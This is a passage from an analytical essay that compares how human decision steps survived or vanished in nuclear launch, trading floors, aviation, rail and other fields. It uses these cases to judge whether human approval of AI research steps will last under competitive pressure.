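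Delay matters more in nuclear launch decisions than in any of the other cases. A missile from the other side of the world arrives in about half an hour, which leaves a president perhaps ten minutes to decide. The United States and the Soviet Union still kept people in the decision through the most dangerous years of the Cold War. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm.

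Nuclear states could wait for a human decision partly because they did not depend on firing first. A country with submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, and Perimeter gave Soviet leaders some of the same assurance. An AI company with a comfortable lead is in a similar position. Automating the launch would also have endangered the country that did it, so countries were less tempted to do it before a rival did.

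In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provides for no inspections or penalties. Neither leader gave up anything he wanted, so the agreement was easy to reach and is little evidence of whether they would agree to limits on AI research.

Congress followed a month later with section 1638 of the annual defence act. According to the text in the legal database ETO AGORA, it is US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear decisions. The campaign group Encode says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it helped develop the provision with congressional staff, and that the provision keeps final authorization firmly under human control. That reading is generous, because the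 provision is a statement of policy and says only what AI "should" not do.

Some lawmakers want something stricter. A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a broader provision on lethal force to this year's defence bill. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put strong limits into the final act. The human step has lasted about forty years with hardly any law requiring it, mainly because the people who hold the authority don't want to give it up.

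### Trading floors

Human traders disappeared quickly from trading floors once customers could trade elsewhere. In the 1990s, traders at LIFFE, a London exchange, bought and sold futures on German government bonds by shouting and signalling to each other. The DTB, a rival exchange in Frankfurt, had offered electronic trading in the same product since 1990.

For years, London kept most of the business because traders want to be where the other traders are. It still had the larger share in early 1997, but by the end of 1998 Frankfurt had practically all of it. LIFFE moved its own trading to screens soon afterwards. *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (2007), by Estelle Cantillon and Pai-Ling Yin, stresses lower fees and the ability to trade from other countries, so speed was not the only reason traders moved from London's trading floor to Frankfurt's screens.

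The traders who defended the floor were well organised and, as members of the exchange, could vote on its future. This didn't help them, because they could block a change at their own exchange but had no say over the exchange in Frankfurt.

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic checks that stop dangerous orders before they reach the market. The chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply with the rule. Nobody approves each trade, because approval would take far longer than the trade itself. In August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The commission found that the firm's controls were inadequate and that its chief executive's certification was defective.

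An AI company could make the same change by replacing its frequent approvals with automatic limits on each experiment and having an executive sign each year to take responsibility for those limits. This would save nearly all the waiting time, but the yearly signature could also become a formality, as it did at Knight.

### Law, delay, visibility and organised interests

| Human step | Legal force | Cost of delay | Visibility of failures | Organised defenders | Result |
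|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second airline pilot | Strong | None, only pay | High | Pilots' unions | Stayed |
| Second person on US freight trains | Strong since 2024, with exceptions | Very low, mainly pay | High | Rail unions | Stayed |
| Lift operator | Weak | Very low, mainly pay | High, but few serious failures | A building workers' union | Went within about 20 years of group control |
| Person giving sedation | Moderate | Low, mainly fees | Fairly high | Anaesthetists | Stayed |
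| Human decision to launch | Weak | Possibly enormous | Extreme | Leaders themselves, some campaigners | Stayed |
| Trader on the London floor | Weak | High | High, in lost money | Members of the exchange | Went within about 8 years |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, especially since the factors tend to occur together. For instance, visible accidents helped unions win the train rule, which now protects the unions' members.

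Still, organised defenders were not enough by themselves. Lift operators and floor traders both had them and lost. In both cases a developer or a foreign exchange could do without the person and take the benefit. Pilots and conductors kept their places where a rule covered all the direct competitors. Sedation is a partial exception. A hospital could legally have gone ahead, but it was hard to do without the anaesthetists' cooperation, and the savings often went to someone else.

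Law also seems to matter more for keeping a human step once it becomes expensive than for starting one. Two-person train crews existed for about thirty years before the federal rule, which came after railroads had begun to see one-person crews as the next way to save money.

Nuclear launch is the only case in which the human step lasted even though delay was a serious disadvantage and the law was weak. An AI company's largest decisions are similar in one respect, because the chief executives who approve them would be giving up their own power if they automated the step. Human approval of large training runs may therefore last longer than competitive pressure alone would suggest. The same reasoning does not apply to smaller approvals, which executives have been happy to delegate.

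### Where the comparison with AI research breaks down

A flight takes as long with two pilots as with one, and the second pilot's salary stays much the same however good the autopilot becomes. An approval step in AI research, however, delays the work, and that delay takes up a larger share of the cycle as the other steps speed up. If a second pilot made every flight four times as long, airlines would have fought the rule much harder, and passengers would have supported them. The trading floor is a better guide on this point, and it is the least encouraging of the six cases.

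Outsiders also notice when a plane crashes or a train burns, and investigators can then find out how many people were on board and what they did. Much of AI research takes place on a company's own computers, and a bad decision may show up only in the behaviour of a later model, if at all. The Citation case suggests that enforcement can be hard even in the open, since the regulator found widespread violations although each jet has a registration number and takes off from airports where people can see who gets in. It is far harder to see that someone signed an approval without judging the work than to see that a pilot is missing.

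EASA and the FRA could ask whether one person was as safe as two because they had long experience with crews of two. Nobody has a comparable safety record for human approval of training runs, so if a company wanted to replace the approver with an AI, neither the company nor a regulator could prove whether the AI was as safe. The outcome would depend heavily on who had the burden of proof. The train rule puts that burden on the railroad, whereas an AI company today can usually decide for itself whether to replace the approver.

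The people who approve steps in AI research have no union. Pilots and conductors defend human steps that are also their jobs, and there are enough of them to strike or influence an election. Perhaps a few dozen people approve the most important research steps. Most of them would keep their jobs if human approval were dropped, and many own shares that gain value when research goes faster. Outside groups such as Encode can campaign for human control without their own jobs at stake, as they did on nuclear weapons, but they can't stop work at an AI company by striking.

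The largest difference from AI research may be time. The final rule on train crews came almost eleven years after Lac-Mégantic, and the court took more than two more years to uphold it. Railroads changed slowly enough for the rule to still be useful. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies expect to have handed all of their research over to AI by 2027 or 2028, so a rule that took as long would arrive about a decade late.
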